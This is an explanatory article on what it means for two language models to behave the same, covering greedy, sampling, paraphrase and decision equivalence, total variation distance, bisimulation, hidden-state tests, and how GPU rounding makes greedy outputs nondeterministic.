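# Grades of behavioural equivalence between generative models

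## What does "behaving the same" mean when answers are random?

Two systems are behaviourally equivalent when, in some stated respect, an observer cannot tell them apart by what they do. The idea is older than language models. Econometricians call two structures observationally equivalent if both imply the same probabilities for the data, and programming-language theorists call two pieces of code observationally equivalent if swapping one for the other inside any larger program never changes the result. The question has become practical for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because developers keep replacing them and often want the new model to keep its predecessor's character. Character here means a model's lasting dispositions: what it values, how it decides when values conflict, and its manner.

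Language models give random answers, so they can't be compared like two pocket calculators, which behave the same if the same keys always give the same number. A model asked the same question twice will usually word its answers differently, and sometimes the substance will differ too. Two copies of the same model can therefore disagree, and two quite different models can agree by chance. For this reason, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2024), in *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models*, compare the whole range of answers and their probabilities instead of single answers.

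### How a language model produces an answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), with the vocabulary cut down to four words, the text "So long and thanks for" leads to "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. Software then picks one token and appends it to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the longer text. This repeats until the software picks a special token that marks the end of the answer.

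It follows that the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the tokens before it:

P(answer) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

Picking the token is called decoding. *Sampling* draws each token at random according to its probability. With unaltered probabilities, this gives an exact random draw from the model's distribution over whole answers (Aboulalaâ, 2026, *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*). *Greedy decoding* always takes the most probable token, so it involves no chance. Sampling can be adjusted with *temperature*, a number by which the software divides the scores before turning them into probabilities. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "all" has a probability of 0.44 at a temperature of 1, 0.59 at 0.5, and 0.95 at 0.1, which is close to greedy decoding. A temperature of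 10 makes the four words almost equally probable.

Most chatbots also discard improbable tokens before drawing one. Aboulalaâ explains that if implausible tokens together hold 3 per cent of the probability at each step, a 500-token answer will almost certainly contain one, and everything after it builds on the mistake. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose combined probability reaches a threshold such as 0.9.

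Greedy decoding can miss the most probable answer because it chooses each token without considering what may follow. Suppose somebody asks whether to take an umbrella, and every possible answer has two tokens. The first is "Yes" with probability 0.6 or "No" with 0.4. After "Yes" comes "definitely" (0.40), "probably" (0.35) or "always" (0.25); after "No" comes "need" (0.9) or "idea" (0.1). Greedy decoding takes "Yes" and then "definitely", an answer with probability 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.24. But "No need" has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The textbook chapter *Beam Search* works through a four-step example in which the greedy answer has probability 0.048, while an answer that takes the second-ranked token at the second step has probability 0.054.

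A model's most probable wording can differ in meaning from the advice it gives most often. In the umbrella example, the single most probable answer advises against the umbrella, but the three answers that begin with "Yes" have a total probability of 0.6, so the model recommends it more often than not.

Long answers also rarely match the greedy output when they are sampled. If the most likely token has probability 0.45 at each of ten steps, all ten are sampled together about once in 2,900 draws. A test of greedy output alone may cover text that users who sample will hardly ever see.

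### The model and the system around it

Strictly, "the model" means a network with its weights, the billions of numbers that are set in training and used to turn a text into next-token probabilities. The term can also mean the deployed system that people use, which includes the weights and much else. The operator adds a system prompt, a text that the software places before the user's input without showing it to the user. According to Jurafsky and Martin, the system prompt for Anthropic's Claude runs to thousands of tokens. The operator also sets the temperature and the cut-offs, chooses the software that runs the network, and may connect tools such as a search engine or a calendar, which the model calls by writing commands in its output.

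Any of these parts can change the behaviour while the product's name stays the same. To save money, a provider may quantize the weights, which means storing them at lower numerical precision. It may also watermark the output by biasing the choice of tokens so that software can later recognise the text. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 with the weights Meta had published. Eleven of the 31 gave a different distribution of answers from that of the published weights, and some were further from it than an entirely different language model would have been.

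A claim that two models behave the same must also specify their settings. *BEAVER* (2025), which presents a method for proving bounds on a language model's output probabilities, treats temperature, top-k and top-p as part of the definition of the distribution being bounded. A comparison between two models therefore has to state whether it concerns two sets of weights under identical settings or two deployed systems as their users meet them. These comparisons can give different results. For example, a developer who changes the weights and rewrites the system prompt to compensate may keep the system's behaviour steady even though the weights, compared on their own, behave differently. Someone should compare the systems to find out whether users will notice the change, and the weights to find out what training did to the model.

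### Four grades of sameness

Even when it is clear what is being compared, "the same" can mean at least four things. Two receptionists at a clinic who take the same kinds of calls can serve as an example.

- *Greedy equivalence*: after every prompt in question, both models produce the same tokens when the software always takes the most probable next token. The receptionists have the same stock reply to each question, word for word, whatever they may say on other occasions.
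- *Sampling equivalence*: after every prompt in question, both models give every possible answer the same probability. Over many calls each sentence comes from one receptionist as often as from the other, rare slips included.
- *Paraphrase equivalence*: after every prompt in question, both models give every meaning the same probability, whatever the wording. One receptionist says "We close at six" as often as the other says "The doors shut at 6 p.m."
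- *Decision equivalence*: in every situation in question, both models take each possible course of action with the same probability. Both receptionists fit in a patient without an appointment equally often, even if one is curt about it and the other apologises.

Sampling equivalence is the strictest of the four. Paraphrase and decision equivalence are looser because they treat many different texts as the same, so each needs a rule for which texts to group together. *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid* (2026) defines such a rule as a function that maps each output to the meaning it expresses, and calls two outputs semantically equivalent when the function gives the same result for both. Rauba and colleagues give a medical example, "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy". A model will generally give these two sentences different probabilities, but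 a patient gets the same recommendation from either. It is less obvious whether "We close at six" and "We usually close around six" share a meaning, and two researchers who disagree about such cases can reach opposite conclusions about whether the same models are equivalent. For decision equivalence, the function maps outputs to actions, and someone has to choose the list of actions.

### Which prompts?

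Each definition contains the words "in question", so a claim of sameness is incomplete until someone specifies which prompts it covers. This prompt set comes in three forms.

The simplest set of prompts is a list. In *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026) gave 32 models the same 10,000 prompts from 13 public benchmarks. Researchers can check a claim about a list prompt by prompt, but the claim covers only the prompts on it. A list of opening questions therefore leaves out the later turns of a conversation, where the prompt is the whole exchange so far.

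A second form is a distribution of prompts, meaning a rule for drawing them at random, such as "requests that users sent last month". Gao and colleagues define their test this way, and Qiao and colleagues note that their list can also serve as a sample from some wider distribution. A claim about a distribution covers prompts that nobody tried, but it gives rare prompts little weight. If two models answer identically except on one prompt in 10,000, where they have no answer in common, an average over the distribution will barely reflect the difference. That difference could still matter, for example if the rare prompt is a request for help with a poisoning.

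The strongest claim covers all prompts, and testing cannot establish it. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, which allows more than 10^51 different prompts of just ten tokens. A claim about all prompts has to rest on an argument about how the models work, which is possible in special cases. For example, Aboulalaâ mentions that reordering a network's hidden units, along with their connections, gives different weights that define exactly the same probabilities. No such argument is available for two models from separate training runs, so claims about them will in practice cover a list or a distribution of prompts.

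### Measuring the distance

Real systems seldom match exactly, so a comparison needs a measure of how far apart they are. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. It runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no outcome in common. Take one prompt, "Should I lend my brother the money?", and suppose that the answers fall into three kinds:

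| Answer | Model A | Model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.5 | 0.3 | +0.2 |
| No | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| It depends | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 |

An event is any group of outcomes. "Yes" has a gap of 0.2, "no" and "it depends" have gaps of 0.1 each, and "anything but yes" has a gap of 0.2 (0.5 against 0.7). The distance is the largest gap, 0.2. You can get the same number faster by adding up the absolute differences for the individual answers and halving the sum: (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.2.

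If a coin toss decides which model answers, and a judge who knows both distributions sees one answer and guesses which model gave it, the judge's best possible success rate is one half plus half the distance. Here that is 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for blind guessing.

The rows of the table can be exact texts, meanings or actions, so the same measure works for sampling, paraphrase and decision equivalence. It also measures the effect of settings. In the textbook example above, the next-token distributions at temperatures 1 and 0.5 are 0.15 apart, although the weights are the same. Over a whole prompt set, one can report the average distance or the distance on the worst prompt. The two can differ greatly, as in the case of the one odd prompt in 10,000.

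### Refuting sameness and certifying it

Researchers can only estimate these distances from samples. They can use the estimates to refute sameness, by showing that two models differ, or to certify it, by showing that the models differ by no more than a stated margin. Failing to show a difference is not enough to certify sameness.

Suppose one model refuses a borderline request in 30 of 50 samples and another in 27 of 50. The observed gap is 6 percentage points, but with so few samples, a 95 per cent confidence interval (roughly, the range of true gaps that fit the data) runs from about −13 to +25 points. Zero is inside that range, so an ordinary significance test would find no significant difference, but a true gap of 20 points is also inside it. If models count as the same when their true refusal rates differ by less than 5 points, these data are not enough to tell whether the two models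 are the same.

The ordinary test assumes that the models are the same and rejects this only on strong evidence, so it tends to find "no difference" when there is little data. A certifying test assumes that the gap between the models exceeds the margin, and concludes that they are the same only if the data rule that out. With little data, it tends not to certify sameness, which is the right default for anyone who wants to rely on the models being the same. Certifying sameness within a narrow margin takes many samples.

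A test can miss a difference between two models because it has too little data, or because its measure doesn't capture that kind of difference. Gao and colleagues tested pairs of models that they had made different on purpose. Their best test compared answers position by position, and with ten samples per prompt it usually detected quantized and watermarked models. Its power, the probability of detecting a real difference, was much lower when the only change was storing the weights in 16 bits instead of 32. They suspect that this change leaves traces that a position-by-position comparison misses. Rare behaviour is the clearest case of too little data. If one model gives a dangerous answer 1 per cent of the time and the other never does, 50 samples from the first model will contain no dangerous answer about 60 per cent of the time.

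No finite number of samples can prove that a distance is exactly zero, because a small enough gap would also fit the data. Greedy equivalence over a list of prompts is the only exception among the four grades, because it involves no sampling. If the serving software returns the same output every time, running each model once on each prompt is enough to check equivalence over that list.

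## Which kinds of sameness imply which?

Paraphrase equivalence is sampling equivalence between classes of answers grouped by meaning, and decision equivalence is sampling equivalence between classes grouped by action. The probability of a class is the sum of the probabilities of its answers. It can be hard in practice to tell which answers share a meaning or an action, but the logical relations between the grades don't depend on how people do this, so the grouping rules are taken as given here.

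Suppose a user asks an assistant to delete a backup. Model P either asks for confirmation, in one of two wordings, or deletes the backup at once. It never refuses. Models Q1, Q2 and Q3 choose among the same answers with different probabilities:

| Answer | P | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Shall I go ahead?" | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| "Do you want me to proceed?" | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
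| "Deleted." | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| A refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |

"Deleted." means that the backup really is gone. Each answer counts as one token, so greedy decoding gives the most probable answer.

The first two answers ask the same thing, so sorting by meaning leaves three classes: asking, deleting and refusing. P gives them probabilities of 0.75, 0.25 and 0. If all that matters is whether the backup survives, sorting by action leaves only two classes, and P deletes the backup with probability 0.25. The total variation distances from P are then:

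| Model | Greedy answer | Distance in exact answers | Distance in meanings | Distance in whether the backup is deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | same as P's | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Q2 | different | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Q3 | different | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |

Q1 matches P only in its greedy answer, and it deletes the backup 5 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for P. Q2 swaps the probabilities of the two questions, which changes the greedy answer but nothing that a user would care about. Q3 refuses nearly half the time, which P never does, yet it deletes the backup exactly as often as P. The zero for Q3 depends on counting asking and refusing as the same action. If they count as different actions, the value is 0.45, and a user who needs the backup deleted might well insist on that distinction.

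### Why sorting can only shrink the distance

In every row of the table, the distance in meanings is no larger than the distance in exact answers. This is true for any two models and any sorting rule, and the proof takes two lines:

1. Take any group of classes and collect all the answers in them. Each model gives the group the same probability as the collected answers, so the gap between the models is the same for both.
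2. The largest gap over groups of classes is therefore one of the gaps over sets of exact answers, and cannot exceed the largest of those, which is the distance before sorting.

Sorting outputs by meaning shrinks the distance when gains and losses in probability fall into the same class. Compared with P, Q1 gives one question 0.50 more probability and the other 0.30 less, so its total probability of asking a question is only 0.20 higher. Q3 gives both questions less probability, so nothing cancels and the distance stays at 0.45.

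The proof requires the same sorting rule for both models. If a grader treats "Shall I go ahead?" as a real question from the old model but as a courtesy from the new one, sorting can produce a nonzero distance between two identical models.

### Exact sameness

The table below shows which grades imply which when no difference is allowed. Where an implication fails, it gives a model as a counterexample.

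| If two models have… | Greedy equivalence? | Sampling equivalence? | Paraphrase equivalence? | Decision equivalence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy equivalence | – | no (Q1) | no (Q1) | no (Q1) |
| Sampling equivalence | yes, with ties broken alike | – | yes | yes |
| Paraphrase equivalence | no (Q2) | no (Q2) | – | only if the action depends on meaning alone |
| Decision equivalence | no (Q3) | no (Q3) | no (Q3) | – |

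Sampling equivalence implies paraphrase and decision equivalence because a distance of zero stays zero when answers are grouped by meaning or decision. It also implies greedy equivalence, except when tokens tie for most probable. The probability of a token after a given beginning is the total probability of answers that start with the beginning plus that token, divided by the total probability of answers that start with the beginning. This assumes that every answer ends, which a length limit guarantees. Two models with the same answer probabilities therefore have the same next-token probabilities at every point that an answer can reach, so their most probable tokens also match. If two tokens both have probability 0.4, however, one system may take the first and another the second.

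The argument also assumes that both models split text into the same tokens, but a successor model may use a new vocabulary. Suppose two models both answer "Deleted." with probability 0.40, "Shall I go ahead?" with 0.32 and "Shall I keep a copy?" with 0.28. One model has a single token for each answer, so its greedy answer is "Deleted." The other starts both questions with the token "Shall", which has a probability of 0.60, so greedy decoding picks "Shall" and then the more likely question, "Shall I go ahead?" Users who sample cannot tell the models apart, but under greedy decoding one deletes the backup and the other asks first.

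Greedy equivalence implies so little because it concerns only the top of the distribution. If two models share a greedy answer to a prompt, their distance on that prompt is at most 1 minus the smaller of the probabilities they give that answer. When both give it at least 0.95, the distance is at most 0.05. For P and Q1 the limit is 0.60, and the actual distance is 0.50. Models rarely produce exactly the greedy text when the answer is long, so for long answers the limit is close to 1 and rules out almost nothing.

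Paraphrase equivalence does not even guarantee greedy answers with the same meaning. A model might ask for confirmation in five wordings, each with probability 0.15, and say "Deleted." with probability 0.25. It asks 75 per cent of the time, just like P, so the two models are paraphrase equivalent. But as in the umbrella example, its most probable wording has a different meaning from its usual answer, so its greedy answer is "Deleted." even though it usually asks for confirmation.

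Paraphrase equivalence does not imply decision equivalence when two answers with the same meaning can have different effects. Suppose two models both announce that they are deleting last year's backup, but one issues a command for the folder `/backups/2025` and the other for `/backups/2026`. A rule that sorts answers by gist puts both in the same class, although the second command destroys the current backup. This rule is arguably too coarse, since the commands differ in meaning. The implication holds if no meaning class contains two answers with different effects. Every action class is then a union of meaning classes, so models at distance zero when answers are sorted by meaning are also at distance zero when they are sorted by action. But the effect may not be clear from the text alone. The two paths could lead to the same folder, in which case the second command would do no harm.

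### Sameness within a tolerance

In practice, a claim of sameness allows differences up to some tolerance. On a single prompt, some of the implications still hold. Two models within 0.05 of each other in exact answers are also within 0.05 in meanings and, if the same sorting rule is applied to both, in actions. But the implication to greedy equivalence fails for any tolerance above zero. A model that gives two answers probabilities of 0.501 and 0.499 is 0.002 away from a model with those probabilities swapped, yet their greedy answers differ.

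The order of models by closeness can also change from one grade to another. Q3 is closer to P than Q1 is in exact answers (a distance of 0.45 against 0.50), further away in meanings (0.45 against 0.20), and closer in whether the backup is deleted (0 against 0.20).

Averaging over prompts weakens the implication most. Two models with an average distance of 0.01 over 10,000 prompts may be identical on 9,900 of them and have no answer in common on the other 100, which could be the requests to delete files, send money or change a patient's dose. The average decision distance over all the prompts would still be at most 0.01, so the proof still holds. But decision equivalence usually concerns the situations in which the choice matters, and on those 100 prompts the models may disagree completely.

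If a share w of the prompts is consequential, an average distance of 0.01 over all prompts guarantees only that the average over the consequential ones is at most 0.01/w. With 5 per cent of prompts consequential, the limit is 0.2; with 1 per cent, it is 1, which is no limit because the distance cannot exceed 1. Two models whose wording differs by 0.5 on every prompt may never differ in what they do. Such a pair would fail a sampling test with a tolerance of 0.01, but they would be safer replacements for each other than a pair that passed while differing on consequential prompts. A limit on the distance at the worst prompt would also hold for the consequential prompts, so a small distance would again limit differences in what the models do. Testing can support such a limit only for a list of prompts.

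### Traces and bisimulation

Computer scientists have faced a similar choice for decades in deciding when two processes, meaning the behaviour of systems such as programs and communication protocols, count as equal. *The Linear Time – Branching Time Spectrum* (van Glabbeek, 1990) orders eleven notions of equality by how many processes each one treats as the same, and an expanded version, *The Linear Time -- Branching Time Spectrum I*, has fifteen. Like the four grades here, these notions do not form a single line, since some neither imply nor follow from one another. Van Glabbeek also argued that process theory should not look for the one true notion, since the suitable one depends on the system's environment and on what its user cares about.

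The loosest notion in his ordering is *trace equivalence*, which treats two processes as the same if they can perform the same sequences of actions. The strictest is *bisimulation*, which also compares what each process could still do at each step. The standard illustration is a pair of vending machines. After a customer inserts a coin, the first machine lets the customer press either "tea" or "coffee". The second selects one of the drinks internally when the coin is inserted, and only that drink's button then works. Both machines can produce the sequences "coin, tea" and "coin, coffee", so they are trace equivalent. They are not bisimilar, because after the coin the first machine still has two options and the second has one.

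A bisimulation is a pairing of the states of two systems. If one of two paired states can move to a new state by some action, the other must be able to move by the same action to a state paired with that new state. Two systems are bisimilar if some bisimulation pairs their starting states.

Van Glabbeek's ordering leaves out probabilities, but both notions have probabilistic forms. These are often studied in labelled Markov chains, systems that move at random between labelled states. According to *Minimising the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (2024), two such chains are trace equivalent if every sequence of labels has the same probability in both. Trace equivalence is the same as a total variation distance of zero, according to *Comparing Labelled Markov Decision Processes* (2020). If the labels are tokens, it is also the same as sampling equivalence.

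*Bisimulation Through Probabilistic Testing* (Larsen and Skou, 1989) introduced the probabilistic form of bisimulation. It groups a system's states into classes so that, for every action, any two states in the same class have the same total probability of moving into each class. Paraphrase equivalence groups a system's answers instead. Probabilistic bisimilarity implies trace equivalence, but the converse fails.

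A finer equivalence also takes into account the order in which a system makes its random choices. Van Glabbeek, Steffen and colleagues, in *Reactive, Generative, and Stratified Models of Probabilistic Processes*, give the example of a scheduler that divides a computer's time between a clean-up program and two users. One version gives each of the three a third. Another first gives the clean-up program a third and the users two thirds, then splits the users' share evenly. The shares are the same until one user loses access, when the clean-up program's share rises to half under the first version but stays at a third under the second.

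The same thing can happen to the two models with different vocabularies above. Suppose that the operator blocks the answer "Shall I keep a copy?" and the software rescales the remaining probabilities at each step. The model with one token per answer now outputs "Deleted." with probability 0.40/0.72, or about 0.56. The model that starts its questions with "Shall" still outputs "Deleted." with probability 0.40, because the block only affects steps after its first token. Two models can thus be sampling equivalent under some settings but differ in their decisions under others.

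### When the text fixes the model's state

For language models, trace equivalence and bisimulation mostly coincide, because a basic language model has no memory apart from the text. Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, accordingly treat the whole conversation so far as the state of an agent (a language model that uses tools over many steps). If two models with the same vocabulary are sampling equivalent after every text that a conversation can reach, pairing each text in one model with the same text in the other gives a bisimulation. This is because the next-token probabilities agree and each token takes both models to the same longer text. Agreement on a list of opening questions is not enough to establish a bisimulation.

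Once outputs are sorted by meaning, equal probabilities no longer guarantee equal probabilities after the conversation continues, because the model's response depends on the exact words and not just on their class. Dixon (2026), in *Foundations of Stochastic Lexical Calculus*, gives the example of two market reports that both lead to probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for a favourable, a mixed and an unfavourable outlook. One report is optimistic because inflation is falling, the other because company earnings are improving. If both then continue with the news that inflation has unexpectedly risen, the first outlook may worsen much more than the second.

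In the backup example, P and Q2 agree in meaning on the first turn, but a claim about the whole conversation also has to cover what each model does after the user replies. The comparison has to hold across conversations that differ in wording, since P may have written "Shall I go ahead?" where Q2 wrote "Do you want me to proceed?" For this, Larsen and Skou's condition requires all the texts in a class to have the same probabilities of leading to each of the next classes. There is some evidence that language models do not meet such a condition unaided. When Dixon tested whether a model's probabilities over such outlooks stay stable, the raw probabilities depended too much on how the prompt was presented to pass a test fixed in advance. A three-state summary passed only after calibration for each prompt. The experiment followed only 30 sequences of eight steps, so it is weak evidence about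 other subjects or longer conversations.

Abichandani and colleagues use the idea of bisimulation to measure how consistent a single agent is. They start two independent runs from the same conversation and compare the actions in pairs. A pair scores 0 if each action implies the other, 1 if they contradict each other, and 0.5 otherwise. The total is the expected score at the current step plus a discounted total for later steps. It therefore includes disagreements that appear only at later steps, but it is not a distance between models, because a model compared with itself can score above 0. If asking and deleting count as contradictory, two independent first answers from P contradict each other with probability 1 − (0.75² + 0.25²) = 0.375, whereas the total variation distance between P and itself is 0.

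Small differences also build up over a long answer. Suppose the next-token distributions of two models are never more than 0.001 apart. One can then draw their tokens jointly so that they agree at each step with probability at least 0.999, and over all 500 tokens of an answer with probability at least 0.999^500, or about 0.61. The distance between whole answers can therefore be as large as 0.39. *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (2017) derives the smallest general bound of this sort, which depends on the length of the trace. A tolerance that looks strict for a single token may be loose for a page of text, and looser still for an agent that takes hundreds of steps.

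### When the model has hidden state

Two systems can also be trace equivalent without being bisimilar when one of them stores something that the visible text does not contain. In Hangman, for example, a host thinks of a word and a player guesses its letters. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) prove in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* that a host whose replies depend only on the public conversation cannot both leave more than one word possible and answer consistently with a word fixed in advance. Suppose the board shows "ca_" and only "cat" and "car" still fit. If the player guesses "t", the host must say yes if the secret is "cat" and no if it is "car". The public conversation is the same in both cases, so a host that relies on it alone has the same probability of saying yes in both.

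A reasoning model, which writes private notes before it answers, still has the problem on a standard chat interface. It may choose a word in its notes, but the interface discards the notes between turns.

Two models can be trace equivalent without being bisimilar. In a word-guessing game, one host might pick a word at random at the start and keep it, while another picks a new word at random each turn from those that fit its earlier answers, replies accordingly and then forgets the word. Every possible game has the same probability with either host, so the two are trace equivalent, and a player may never notice the difference within a single game. They are not bisimilar, because the first host's future replies depend on a word that the second host does not have.

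Copying the game at "ca_" and guessing "t" in one copy and "r" in the other can expose the difference. The host with a fixed word says yes in exactly one copy. The host that picks afresh says yes in both with probability 0.25 and in neither with probability 0.25, so the test detects it half the time. Baldelli and colleagues used a test of this kind. They split a conversation into branches, asked the model in one branch to reveal its secret, and asked in each of the others whether the secret was a particular candidate that still fitted. They did the same with a simulated patient who has an undisclosed illness, an exercise for medical students. Ordinary chat models failed at every scale tested, as did systems that retrieve notes from past conversations. Agents with a private working memory, which the software updates and feeds back to the model at each turn, could keep to one secret.

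A tester's ability to tell systems apart thus depends on whether the tester can copy a system partway through a run. The tests of Larsen and Skou allow this, and van Glabbeek and colleagues report that these tests can distinguish any two processes that are not probabilistically bisimilar, with a probability arbitrarily close to 1. Cheung, Stoelinga and Vaandrager (2007), in *A Testing Scenario for Probabilistic Processes*, consider an observer who can only run a process from the start and record what it does. They prove that no finite statistical test of this sort can distinguish two processes with equivalent trace distributions.

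The state of an ordinary chat model is easy to copy, since anyone who can submit the whole conversation as a prompt can restart from any point in it. A product that keeps memories about its users is harder to test because its answers also depend on those memories, so a claim of sameness has to treat them as part of the prompt. If the tester can read the memory and supply it to both models, the conversation and the memory together determine the state. If not, two products may produce the same conversations with the same probabilities and still differ in which later answers their memories have already determined.

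## What does it show if two models give the same greedy output?

Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, so it outputs "yes" whether a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.99 or 0.51. If two models give the same 500-token answer to a prompt, they ranked the same token first at each of those 500 positions. The match doesn't show how far ahead that token was, or what either model would write after any other prefix.

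Comparing greedy outputs takes little compute and gives an exact result. Each model runs once per prompt, and a program checks whether the two texts are identical. Nobody has to choose a sorting rule, a tolerance or a number of samples. However, the comparison assumes that a model gives the same greedy output every time, which isn't true on most deployed systems.

### One model, 80 greedy answers

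*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), a post by Horace He at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, tested the assumption on Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The model answered the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, with 1,000 tokens per answer. It gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 answers agreed for the first 102 tokens, which ended with "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At the 103rd token, 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are correct, since Queens is part of New York City. The answers split further later on.

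An exact comparison would work badly here. No answer appeared more than 78 times, so any given run matches at most 77 of the other 999. Two runs of the same model would therefore produce different texts more than 92 per cent of the time.

The cause is rounding. A computer stores most numbers with a limited number of digits and rounds after each addition, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which it rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,230 + 8 = 1,238 rounds to 1,240. From there, the post traces the different answers to the number of people using the server:

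1. To compute the scores of the next token, the software adds up very long lists of numbers. It divides this work among the many cores of a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most language models.
2. A server processes the requests of several users together, as a batch. The fastest way to divide the sums depends on the size of the batch, so a different batch size can change the order of the additions.
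3. The batch size depends on how many other requests the server is handling at that moment, which a user can neither see nor control.
4. The scores for the same prompt therefore vary slightly between runs. If two tokens are nearly tied for first place, the variation can change which one wins, and everything after that token continues a different text.

The post rejects a common explanation, that GPU cores finish their work in an unpredictable order and the software adds their results as they arrive. It quotes a statement of this explanation from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025). The post notes that a GPU gives exactly the same result when it repeats one matrix multiplication 1,000 times. The operations a language model uses to produce text normally add numbers in a fixed order for a given batch size, so a server that received exactly the same set of requests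 again would give the same outputs.

The fix was to rewrite these operations so that they split every sum in the same way at any batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical, but the software was slower. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds after some optimisation.

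LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models. In sets of 50 trials, the ordinary mode produced up to 18 different outputs, while the deterministic mode always produced one. The two faster versions of the deterministic mode had an average slowdown of about 34 per cent. LMSYS recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility, so most public services probably don't use it.

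### How often a near-tie changes the answer

Even with a fixed batch size, the order of additions can change with the hardware. Yuan and colleagues ran four open-weight models under greedy decoding in 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. In the usual 16-bit arithmetic, a DeepSeek reasoning model with 7 billion parameters gave diverging answers on more than 90 per cent of problems in a mathematics benchmark. With 32-bit arithmetic, the share fell to 2.2 per cent.

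In one example, the two most likely tokens were "know", at 49.75 per cent, and "have", at 43.91 per cent. Another set-up gave "have" 46.65 per cent and "know" 46.64 per cent, so the greedy choice changed. The conference version of *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that such flips can affect scores as well as wording. On 30 competition problems, the DeepSeek model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups, compared with less than 2 points for the two models that don't write out long reasoning.

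To explain how often to expect a flip, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, measured the gap between the scores of the top two tokens at 2.6 million positions in three models' answers. The typical gap was large, but at about 1 per cent of positions it was below 0.1. A gap of 0.1 gives the two tokens probabilities of roughly 52.5 and 47.5 per cent if no others are in contention. Switching to another type of GPU typically changed the gap by 0.063 in 16-bit arithmetic.

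A flip requires a shift that is larger than the gap and in the right direction, and about half of shifts are in the right direction. For small x, the share of positions with a gap below x is roughly 0.1x. With a typical shift of 0.063, the chance of a flip at any one token is therefore about ½ × 0.1 × 0.063, or 0.3 per cent. The chance of at least one flip is about 15 per cent over an answer of 50 tokens and 79 per cent over 500 tokens. The calculation is rough because it uses a typical shift instead of averaging over all shifts, but it fits the measurements. Between 31 and 100 per cent of problems, depending on the model and benchmark, had different greedy answers on at least two of three GPU types. On a single GPU, differences in the batches alone made up to 25 per cent of paired runs diverge.

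More precise arithmetic makes flips rarer but does not eliminate them. The share of positions at risk is proportional to the rounding error, so an error ten times smaller leaves a tenth of the flips. When Cooper and colleagues stored the weights in 16 bits but computed in 32, up to 0.5 per cent of problems still diverged between GPU types. Fixing the order of additions in most of the network removed nearly all of these divergences. The one problem that still diverged had a single flipped token, among 381,426 positions in that benchmark, and the flip came from a part of the network where they had not fixed the order.

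They also found a source of mismatches unrelated to rounding. The software for one Llama model inserts the current date into the system prompt. When a series of runs continued past midnight, the prompt changed, and this alone made the greedy answers differ on up to 37.6 per cent of problems. Anyone who compares two systems should check the full text that each model received, not just what the user typed.

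Greedy equivalence is thus both too strict and too weak. A deployed model can fail to match its own earlier output because other people are using the server. In the backup example above, model Q1 passes the test although it deletes the backup far less often than P. The test also becomes stricter as answers get longer, since two systems that usually agree on 50 tokens may rarely agree on 500. Exact agreement on many long answers is strong evidence that two systems run the same weights in much the same way, because even a change of GPU usually breaks it. A mismatch is much harder to interpret without knowing how often each model's output differs between its own runs.

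A tester learns more from where two answers first differ and how close the top two tokens were at that point. Rounding could explain the difference if the leading token was barely ahead, but almost certainly not if that token had a probability of 0.99.

### Prompts on which two tokens tie

Near-ties make answers harder to repeat, but they are useful for detecting changes to a model. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) use them to test whether the model behind a service has changed, using only the service's output. They call a prompt a *border input* if two or more tokens are tied for first place in the answer.

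Suppose that a tiny change to a model's weights raises the score of one token by 0.01 relative to its rival. The table shows the probability of the leading token when the two were tied before the change, and when one already led by 1 and the change reduces its lead to 0.99:

| Temperature | Tie: before | Tie: after | Clear lead: before | Clear lead: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50.2% | 73.1% | 72.9% |
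| 0.1 | 50% | 52.5% | 99.995% | 99.995% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 73.1% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 99.995% | 100% | 100% |

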